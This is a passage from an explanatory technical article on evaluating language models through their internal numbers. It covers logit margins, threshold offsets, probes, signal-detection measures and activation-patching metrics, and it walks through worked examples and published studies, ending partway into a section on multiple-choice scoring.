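# Logit Margins, Calibration Error and Activation Projections as Measures of Language Model Behaviour

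## Logits, behaviour and what makes a measure valid

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and people mostly judge it by what it writes, such as whether it gets an answer right or refuses a dangerous request. Evaluators also often use the numbers the network computes to produce each word, either alongside the text or in place of it. Some compare the scores a model gives to two possible answers (logit margins). Some check whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time (calibration). Others measure how far the network's internal state extends in a direction that is supposed to represent something like honesty or harmful intent (projections). Each of these numbers is a proxy for something else, and how good a proxy it is depends on how models produce text.

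### From text to logits and back to text

A tokenizer first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that follow in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier positions in the text to the list at each position, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. The list after a given layer is the hidden state for that layer and position, and activation projections are computed from these hidden states.

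After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is

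p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W · LN(h))

where h is the final hidden state, LN the normalisation and W the matrix.

Suppose a prompt ends in a yes-or-no question and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model gives YES a logit of 2, NO a logit of 1 and "The" a logit of 3. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09, and dividing each by their total, 30.19, gives probabilities of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If every logit were 10 higher, the probabilities would be the same. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the gap between YES and NO (the logit margin, here 1) is more useful than either logit alone.

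To produce text, a program has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so the reply here begins with "The". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one reply in four would begin with YES. Before applying the softmax, the program divides the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "The" rises from 0.67 to 0.87, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. A reply that begins with "The" may continue "answer is yes" or "answer is no", and the logits at the first position do not determine which.

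An evaluator can also start from a finished text and compute how probable the model makes it. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. In the example, YES has a log-probability of −1.41. If the model then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, a log-probability of −0.69, the log-likelihood of "YES." is −2.10. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop a popular evaluation library, describe the procedure in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). The evaluator joins the prompt and answer, drops the last token, runs the model once, and adds up the log-probabilities at the answer's positions. One run is enough because a transformer outputs a prediction at every position of its input at once. The same run shows whether greedy decoding would have produced the answer,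 which requires every answer token to have the highest logit at its position. "YES." fails this check because its first token does not have the highest logit. Long answers add more negative terms than short ones, so evaluators often divide the sum by the number of tokens or bytes. Expressing log-likelihood in bits per byte allows comparison between models with different tokenizers.

### Base models, chat models and behaviour

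Developers train a base model only to predict text. A chat model is trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which can greatly change the probabilities at the start of a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma4-31B on grade-school mathematics problems. The experiment forced replies to begin with progressively lower-ranked tokens from the model's own ranking, let the model finish, and checked the answers. In the base version, the share of correct answers fell from 70.01% with the top-ranked first token to 55.30% with the twentieth. The chat version put 0.995 of its probability on a single first token and about 0.0000003 on the twentieth, yet its share of correct answers stayed nearly the same whichever token came first. In that chat model, the first-token probabilities mostly reflected how replies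 start and carried little information about whether the final answer would be right.

In a free-form test, the model writes its own reply and the evaluator then works out which answer it gave. In a forced choice, the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. Dropping "The" from the example and rescaling leaves YES at 0.73 and NO at 0.27, so the evaluator records YES, even though greedy decoding would not have started the reply with it. First-token evaluation takes these probabilities at the first position of the reply, without letting the model write anything.

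In the example, the forced choice discards two thirds of the probability, but the loss can be much smaller. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used templates in which the next word should be one of a few options, such as Red or Blue. With few exceptions, the chat models put more total probability on those options than their base versions did. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, however, *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token answers with the text that chat models of the time wrote, and found that the first-token answer "heavily misrepresents" the text. It questions first-token answers most strongly on sensitive topics, where a model may well refuse to answer.

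Behaviour means the text or actions that a model produces under the settings in which it is used. These settings include the developer's instructions, the decoding method, the temperature and any tools the model can call, so one model can behave differently in two products. A forced-choice YES is therefore behaviour only where the product works by forced choice, as when a content filter compares two logits and acts on the larger. For a chatbot, it is a prediction about behaviour and can be wrong. Capability is one step further removed from the logits, because researchers observe capabilities in behaviour, as Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

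### Why evaluators use internal numbers

Cost is the plainest reason. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, count the runs of the network, usually called forward passes. Scoring one known answer takes one pass, scoring K candidate answers takes K, and writing an answer takes one pass per token. For the question "What is gravity?", scoring "Downward force on objects." takes a single pass. Choosing between that and one wrong answer takes two, and writing it out takes five, counting the end marker. The three researchers also timed four benchmarks on one graphics card, with three sizes of an open base model called Pythia. The averages, in minutes, were:

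| Benchmark | Writing the answer | Scoring several answers | Scoring only the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 14.80 | 7.08 | 2.36 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 30.51 | 2.27 | 1.49 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 71.68 | 12.92 | 4.11 |
| HumanEval (code) | 114.92 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Code gains most because written solutions can be very long. GSM8K gains least, probably because its candidate answers contain whole chains of reasoning, which also take time to score. One-token answers take even less compute. Biderman and colleagues point out that a single pass gives the log-probabilities of all such answers, so comparing YES with NO takes only one pass.

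Internal numbers also need no parsing. To grade free-form text, an evaluator has to find the answer in it, often with hand-written search patterns, and a pattern that suits one model's phrasing can miss another's. A low score may then reflect wrong answers or only answers in an unexpected form. However, internal numbers can be hard to get, because many model APIs return only a few log-probabilities or none.

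Accuracy can jump even when token-level probability improves smoothly. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, it succeeds 3% of the time; at 0.7 the figure is 17%, and at 0.9 it is 59%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this argument to Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who use it against "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Du and colleagues argue that some of the jumps remain under smoother metrics, so scoring doesn't explain all of them.

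Smooth scores have a practical use whichever side is right. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) divides the spread of scores between models (signal) by the variation in one model's score over the last stages of its training (noise). Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a coding benchmark. On benchmarks with a higher ratio, small models' scores also predicted more reliably which training data would produce the better large model.

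### Three tests of validity

A measure can be easy to compute, smooth and repeatable and still capture the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain how social scientists deal with this problem. Many things social scientists study, such as socioeconomic status, are constructs, which are abstractions that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from something observable. Construct validity is the extent to which the measurements capture the construct. One of the paper's examples is a set of American healthcare models that used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. Black patients had had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their costs were lower and the models underestimated their needs. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property.

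Evaluators of language models often don't test whether their measures are valid. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

AUC and rank correlation come up in nearly every such check. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (a correct answer, say) above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It needs no cut-off, which is why *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses it for sentence probabilities, which have no natural cut-off. Rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the same models or prompts, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 a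 complete reversal. Spearman's version correlates the rank numbers, and Kendall's is based on how many pairs come in the same order. Neither AUC nor rank correlation changes if every score rises by the same amount, so a measure with a perfect AUC can still misclassify most cases if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

An internal measure has convergent validity if it agrees with behaviour on the same prompts. Hangya and colleagues show that agreement can depend on a small change in method. They ranked eight small base models by their written answers to TriviaQA, and again by scores that needed no writing. The Spearman correlation with the written results was 0.90 when the models chose between several candidate answers, but −0.90, nearly a reversal, when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer alone. That score ignores wrong answers to which the model assigns an even higher probability,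 though the researchers say the reversal needs more study. Agreement in ranking models is also weaker evidence than agreement prompt by prompt, because errors on single prompts can cancel out in a model's average.

When an internal measure disagrees with a model's scored behaviour, either the measure or the scoring may be at fault. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked some of their rankings against HELM, an earlier large study. On four benchmarks where models wrote free text and had to match a label exactly, the average Spearman correlation between the two studies was 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. The low correlation was probably due to formatting, since HELM had shown its models worked examples in the prompt and Desai and colleagues had not.

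A measure has discriminant validity if it does not track things it is not meant to measure. The usual confound is general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that researchers should routinely measure how far a safety score correlates with capability, because otherwise a developer can present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. In the data of Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, followed scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. This is partly because a model may miss a BBQ item through either prejudice or poor reasoning. For example, one item mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. Model size is another confound. Kearns found that when researchers use standard statistical models to extract "capabilities" from many benchmark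 scores, the result is often a proxy for the number of parameters.

A score can also measure answer format by accident. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). They scored only written replies, so the result does not apply directly to logits. It is still a reason to be careful when two forced-choice scores agree and nobody has compared either with free-form text.

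Finally, a measure has predictive validity if it forecasts behaviour on other prompts. This matters because evaluators usually fit something, such as a cut-off or a direction, to their first set of prompts, and the fitting itself partly accounts for good results there. Hangya and colleagues ran a version of this test by comparing multiple-choice scores on one benchmark with written answers on another from the same field. Multiple-choice scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ranked the models in nearly the same order as their written answers to TriviaQA, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, had a correlation of −0.30 with written answers on SQuAD, which is indistinguishable from no relation with so few models. The researchers suspect that BoolQ is less reliable because its options are the short words Yes and No, which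 are also the tokens that many logit margins compare.

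## Logit margins: what the gap between two answers measures

A logit margin is the logit of one possible answer minus the logit of another. Interpretability researchers, who study how a network computes its output, usually call it the logit difference. It has two main uses. Evaluators check whether the logit of YES minus the logit of NO is higher on questions where YES is right, and interpretability researchers alter something inside the network and measure how much the margin changes.

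### Definition and invariances

Let z(YES) and z(NO) be the two logits at the position where the answer starts. The margin is

m = z(YES) − z(NO)

The softmax divides exp(z) by the same total for both answers, so the total cancels in their ratio:

p(YES) / p(NO) = exp(z(YES)) / exp(z(NO)) = exp(m)

Taking logarithms gives m = log p(YES) − log p(NO), so the margin is the log of the odds of YES against NO. In the earlier example, with logits of 2 for YES, 1 for NO and 3 for "The", the margin is 1 and YES is 2.72 times as probable as NO. At a margin of 0 the two are equally probable, and at 3.5 the odds are about 33 to 1.

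Like the probabilities, the margin stays the same if every logit rises by the same amount, but multiplying every logit changes it. For example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, which raises the margin from 1 to 2 and the odds from 2.72 to 7.39. The margin keeps its sign, and ranking prompts by margin gives the same order if the factor is the same for all of them. AUC therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but the size of a margin does, which matters when two models' logits differ in scale.

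The margin does not depend on the logit of "The", although greedy decoding would output that token. If that logit rose from 3 to 10, the probability of YES would drop from 0.24 to about 0.0003, but the margin would still be 1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) therefore also reports the difference between the two probabilities for tasks where neighbouring tokens may receive much of the probability. In this example, that difference would fall from 0.15 to 0.0002.

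The margin is also the dot product of the normalised final hidden state and a fixed direction, the difference between the output matrix's YES and NO rows. Components of the normalised state perpendicular to this direction do not affect the margin.

### Ranking and threshold

In a forced choice, the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, so its accuracy depends both on how well the margin ranks the questions and on where zero falls among them. For example, a model might have margins of 6 and 5 on two questions where YES is right, and 4 and 3 on two where NO is right. The ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1, but every margin is positive, so the model answers YES four times and scores 50%. A cut-off of 4.5 instead of 0 would give 100%. The threshold offset measures how many standard deviations the average margin lies from zero. Here the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation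 is 1.12, so the offset is about 4.

Psychologists make the same separation in signal detection theory, where they call the ranking ability sensitivity and the position of the cut-off the criterion. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to models that must decide whether to act, for example by calling a tool. Let H be the share of cases in which the model acts when it should, and F the share in which it acts when it shouldn't. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the normal distribution function, the standard estimates are

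sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

criterion c = −½ (Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F))

A model with H = 0.84 and F = 0.50 has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of −0.5, so it acts readily. A model with H = 0.50 and F = 0.16 also has a sensitivity of 1, but its criterion is +0.5. Both models are right 67% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case. Dong and colleagues found a similar pair of real models on When2Call, a benchmark for tool use. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples. The formulas use only the models' answers. An evaluator with access to logits can see the ranking even in a model that always acts, for which H and F are both 1 and the formulas are undefined.

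### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied such a model in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a chat model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model had to reply with one word, YES or NO. The 600 sets of premises came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Each set appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change of meaning. In 527 of the 600 false conclusions, the change reversed the statement, for example by adding a negation. The rest swapped entities or parts of the sentence.

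The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more false conclusions that the researchers generated by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two options made no difference.

The margins, by contrast, had an AUC of 0.887, so a random valid conclusion had a higher margin than a random invalid one nearly nine times in ten. However, all 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier, on hidden states from the middle of the network, using 29 logical structures for training and the thirtieth for testing, with each structure held out in turn. The probe's AUC was 0.964. Most of the information the probe extracted from the hidden states was therefore already present in the two logits.

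Next, they fitted a single new cut-off on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, again repeating this for all 30. The best cut-off was about 2.93, so an answer counted as YES only when YES was at least about 19 times as probable as NO. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. A common alternative estimates a model's bias from prompts whose real content is replaced with placeholder text. It reached only 55.9%, and its estimates moved by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder.

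Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new cut-off. With four examples, the threshold offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations and accuracy rose to about 82%, while AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). The ranking of questions by margin stayed broadly similar (rank correlation 0.79). In this case, the examples mostly shifted the margins and added little to the model's ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cut-off on the original margins could achieve. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens add computation, but they did not study how.

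### How far the threshold explains accuracy

A result from a single model and prompt might not generalise, so Villuri and colleagues tested 120 configurations, combining five models from three families with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders. In 90 of these, the labels had a relevant meaning, as YES and NO do. Across those 90, the rank correlation between the size of the threshold offset and accuracy was −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance.

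Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because if half the answers are YES and nearly every margin is positive, accuracy must be close to 50% however good the ranking is. The ranking stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed, which is more informative. Within a model, AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fitting one threshold per configuration reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 0.107 to 0.022, so most of that model's apparent sensitivity to wording came from the threshold.

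However, the best cut-off depends on the prompt. When the researchers applied a cut-off from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77–83% if the two had similar offsets and 63–75% if their offsets differed by two standard deviations. Evaluators who report threshold-corrected results therefore have to say which prompts they used to set the cut-off.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction of the bias also varies between models, with some strongly favouring "yes" and others "no". Its baseline uses the lower of the accuracies on yes-questions and no-questions, because an average can look good even when a strong bias puts one of them near zero.

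Later training seems to affect the threshold in some cases and the ranking in others. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model, as shifting the threshold. But Villuri and colleagues found a large offset (2.6 standard deviations) in the base version of their 0.6B model and almost none in the 4B base model. Later training therefore can't be the only source of the offset in the smaller model.

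Correcting a model's threshold can also remove a real part of its behaviour from the score. A model that answers No too often may be biased towards the word "No", or it may be cautious about acting. Dong and colleagues separated these by reversing the question, so that No meant acting. Their test set described physical situations, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asked whether using the tool was wise. In 4 of 16 models, bias towards the word "No" explained nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 were still cautious after the researchers removed that bias from the estimate. Such caution is part of how a deployed assistant behaves, so a score that corrects for it doesn't accurately describe the assistant.

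The separation also appeared in larger models in the same experiments. Across 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which have the same number of parameters, had criteria on opposite sides of the neutral point. Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion by adding a direction to the models' activations, and then by training models to imitate their own altered versions. That training did not significantly change sensitivity.

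### Failures that a new threshold cannot repair

The larger Qwen3 models had almost no threshold problem on the logic questions, but one of them had trouble giving an answer. In the table, "corrected" means forced-choice accuracy after moving the threshold.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
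| Corrected accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In free-form testing, 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as wrong. Of the other replies, 93.7% were right, close to the forced-choice figure. The margin predicted well which answer the 8B model favoured, but it was a poor predictor of whether the model would give either answer.

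The answer labels caused a more serious failure. In the remaining 30 of the 120 configurations, the model had to reply with an arbitrary letter, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin AUC fell to 0.03. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the model separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. Moving the cut-off left accuracy at about 50%, because it doesn't reverse the ranking. Reversing the margin's sign would give an AUC of 0.97, but an evaluator would need some questions with known answers to tell that this was necessary.

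A maze task tested whether the method would always find hidden knowledge. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the candidate answer states where it ends. Every false answer was the true endpoint of another path, so the coordinates alone didn't reveal which answers were true, and a probe given only the candidate had an AUC of 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, its margin AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both close to guessing. On paths of two or three steps, they were 0.587 and 0.704. A probe therefore doesn't find hidden knowledge in every model that gives uninformative answers.

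Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for such a model. If the margin ranks the questions well, the verdict is present in the logits and the threshold is wrong, so a new threshold or worked examples should help. If a probe works but the margin's AUC is near 0.5, the network has computed the verdict, but it isn't represented along the direction between the two answer words, and recovering it requires access to hidden states. If the probe's AUC is also near 0.5, no layer contains a verdict that a linear probe can find. A more complex classifier might still find one, so this result doesn't prove that the verdict is absent. The reversed letters fit none of these explanations, since an AUC of 0.03 is as far from chance as 0.97.

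On the logic questions, misplaced thresholds explained most of the gap between answers and hidden states. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in the 0.6B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six open base models and their chat versions on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them in reverse. Laubrock points out that a biased threshold cannot produce a ranking below chance, because it affects all texts alike. On average, the chat versions separated the texts less well than the base versions.

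For negated statements, Laubrock found that training had the opposite effect. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models made little use of this distinction in their answers. The chat versions largely corrected this. Models can therefore often fail to use such a distinction in their answers, and whether later training reduces or worsens the failure depends on the task.

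### Does a good margin show that the model knows the answer?

A logit margin that favours the right answer shows that the model knows the answer only if several premises hold. People often make this inference, and the experiments provide evidence about each premise.

"Good" has to mean good across many questions, because a positive margin on one question shows very little. Qwen3-0.6B had positive margins on all 600 valid conclusions and also on all 600 invalid ones, so someone who looked only at the valid ones would have credited it with perfect knowledge. Only comparing valid with invalid conclusions showed that the margin contained any information. The logic results support this stricter reading of the premise when the labels are YES and NO, but the results with reversed letters show that it can fail when only the labels change.

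The margin must also be higher because the model has worked out the answer, not because valid conclusions look different. Villuri and colleagues checked this for the probe, which had an AUC of 0.962 with the full question and 0.817 with the premises removed. False conclusions often contained a negation, which made many of them recognisable without any logic. The evidence for reasoning is stronger on sentences in which two entities had swapped roles, so that the true and false versions used the same words. Removing the premises from these questions lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592. The probe thus picked up some reasoning, but also a good deal of plausibility. They did not run these checks on the margin, so it is uncertain how much of its 0.887 comes from reasoning. On the maze task, which removed such cues, the 0.6B model's margin was barely better than guessing, although a 1.7B model reached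 0.799.

A further premise is that the model can act on the information. An evaluator who chooses the best cut-off makes part of the decision for the model, which never answered NO without that correction. The worked examples are better evidence than the fitted cut-off, because with them the model itself produced both answers and was right about 81% of the time. The model could therefore use the information in ordinary text generation with a suitable prompt, but not with the original one. Anyone making a claim about what the model knows has to specify which prompt the claim refers to.

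Villuri and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by defining "knows" and "expresses" as measurable quantities. A model knows a verdict to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the hidden state, and expresses it to the degree that the answer predicts it. This sense of "knows" is much weaker than the usual one, since a classifier can find information that the network never uses. The researchers acknowledge that their probes are correlational and that they did not test the threshold's causal role by changing it inside the network.

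Good margins over many questions, with surface cues controlled for, support only the conclusion that the two logits contain information about the right answer for this prompt and these labels. Bad margins are even weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. The 4B model's margins were almost always wrong when the labels were letters but nearly always right when they were words.

The study also tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, and used only synthetic questions in English. The one-word answer format also matters, because when the same researchers asked models to write out their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as, or better than, probes on hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, so readers could spot the errors without access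 to the models' internals.

A pilot study by Laubrock gives some evidence about larger models. Four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages were written by AI and rated their confidence. With every prompt, each model recognised at most 16% of the AI-written messages. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings still ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, which looks like a threshold problem. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which a threshold can't explain. Both failures are therefore not limited to models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, although the models wrote these ratings as text, and nobody compared them with logit margins.

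### Margins in activation patching

Interpretability researchers use margins for a different purpose: to find which parts of a network produce an answer. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure with a pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. This is the clean run.
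2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the clean run.

If the third run favours Paris, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The usual score is the share of the margin between Paris and Rome that the patch restores:

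share restored = (m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean margin in full.

The margin suits this purpose because, apart from the final normalisation, it is a linear function of the transformer's hidden state, to which each component adds its result. A component can therefore add 1 to the margin whatever the others contribute. The effect on a probability depends on where it starts. Adding 2 to an answer's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.2% to only 1.5%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give this as a reason to trust the margin most when several measures disagree. They also note that the margin misses components that raise both answers equally, such as one that makes any city name more likely.

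Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice between probability and logit margin can change the result of a patching experiment. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Earlier work had suggested that the network retrieves a fact mainly at the last token of the subject's name. Patches at that token had 4.33 times the total effect of patches at the middle tokens of the name when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by the margin.

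Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In another test, GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier research had found two attention heads, small units within the attention blocks, that lowered the right name's score. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and one of the two heads fell below the detection limit. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was about 0.0005 and both heads went undetected. The margin still detected them, since it has no lower bound.

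Accuracy can also miss a component's effect because it changes only when the top answer switches. If three components each contribute a third of the change needed to switch the answer, testing them one at a time may show no effect for any of them. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for finding candidate components, and consider accuracy more useful for confirming a finished explanation.

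### When the margin moves and the answer does not

A margin is the difference between two logits, so it can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. Suppose the clean run gives Paris a logit of 5 and Rome a logit of 1, and the corrupted run gives the reverse. A patch then damages the network, and Rome falls to 1 while Paris stays at 1. The margin goes from −4 to 0, halfway to the clean run's +4, so the patch scores 50% even though it did not raise the logit for Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is especially likely when researchers patch into a corrupted run, where the wrong answer usually starts with a high probability. They advise looking at the two answers separately.

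*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) points out that some components support the right answer by lowering the logits of its competitors, so a fall in the wrong answer's logit doesn't always mean damage. On questions with four options, the paper compares the change in the right answer's logit with the average change over all four, and separately checks whether the right answer's logit has become the highest.

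A large change in the margin can leave the output unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, tested GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence with two names. The model's average margin in favour of the right name was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Copying the activation along a single direction in one feed-forward block cut the margin by 46.7% on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Cutting a margin of 3.5 by 46.7% leaves about 1.9, at which the right name is still more than six times as probable as the other.

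Makelov and colleagues count such a change as important because three components with the same effect could together switch the answer. That is sensible when tracing a mechanism, but the 4.2% is the relevant figure for judging whether an intervention makes a model safer or more accurate, at least under greedy decoding.

In the same experiment, replacing the whole activation of that block, instead of one direction in it, changed the margin by 8% the opposite way and switched no answers. The researchers concluded that their direction combined two unrelated ones, one that differed between the prompts but had no effect on the output and another that could affect the output but normally stayed constant. Patching along the combined direction moved the margin a long way by activating a pathway that the model did not ordinarily use for the task, so the change in the margin was misleading about how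 the network works.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this kind of excess is widespread. They compared patching along a direction trained to produce the desired answer with copying the entire hidden state, which involves no training. The effects of perpendicular parts of a hidden state add up to approximately the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state moves the margin by 4 and one part alone moves it by 10, the rest must move it by about −6. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole without being a purer representation of the concept.

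In six small models, patching the learned direction moved the margin significantly further than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At the final hidden state, directions trained with the usual objective had median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the whole-state effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. Measuring accuracy alone would often have missed the problem, because in 317 of the 1,103 cases where the learned direction exceeded the whole state at the final hidden state, both patches gave the right answer on every test pair.

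When researchers try to isolate the full set of components behind a behaviour, a higher margin does not always mean a closer match to the original model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that a partial network can recover more than 100% of the full model's margin, or a negative percentage. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues saw the margin range from 1.5 to 5.0 while an early version of their program removed connections from GPT-2 small. The set of components that earlier researchers had found by hand gave a margin of 3.55. Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over the whole vocabulary is from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

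KL divergence also registers changes unrelated to the task, and most single connections change the output so little that rounding errors can be larger than the effect. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) recomputed the KL scores of single connections in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. With a common 16-bit number format, 81.4% of the scores that should have been positive were off by more than 10% or came out negative. The strongest connections were less affected, and 96% of the 1,000 highest-scoring ones were also in the top 1,000 in the precise calculation.

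Recent studies still use margins widely, adjusting them to the task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) averages logits over sets of words for living and non-living things, after finding differences in probability too compressed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares one confidence label with the average of nine others and reports how often the top token changes, so readers can see both the shift in preference and its effect on the output.

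To choose which two answers to compare, researchers need to know something about what the network does. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. They copied activations from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10. The model then answered 3, not 60, because the copied activations carried the position of the larger number, not its value. A margin between 60 and 10 would have missed this effect, so the researchers measured the margin between 3 and 10.

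## Answer probabilities and the text a model writes

A logit margin compares two answers, but most benchmark questions have four or more, and the answers are often whole phrases. Evaluators have several ways of using a model's probabilities to pick an answer, and these can give different results for the same model and question. The answer picked can also differ from what the model writes when it is free to write anything, and this difference matters more to anyone using the score to predict behaviour.

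### Scoring by letter and scoring by full answer

First-token evaluation of a multiple-choice question usually takes four steps:

1. Put the question and the options in a prompt, with a letter before each option, and often end with "Answer:".
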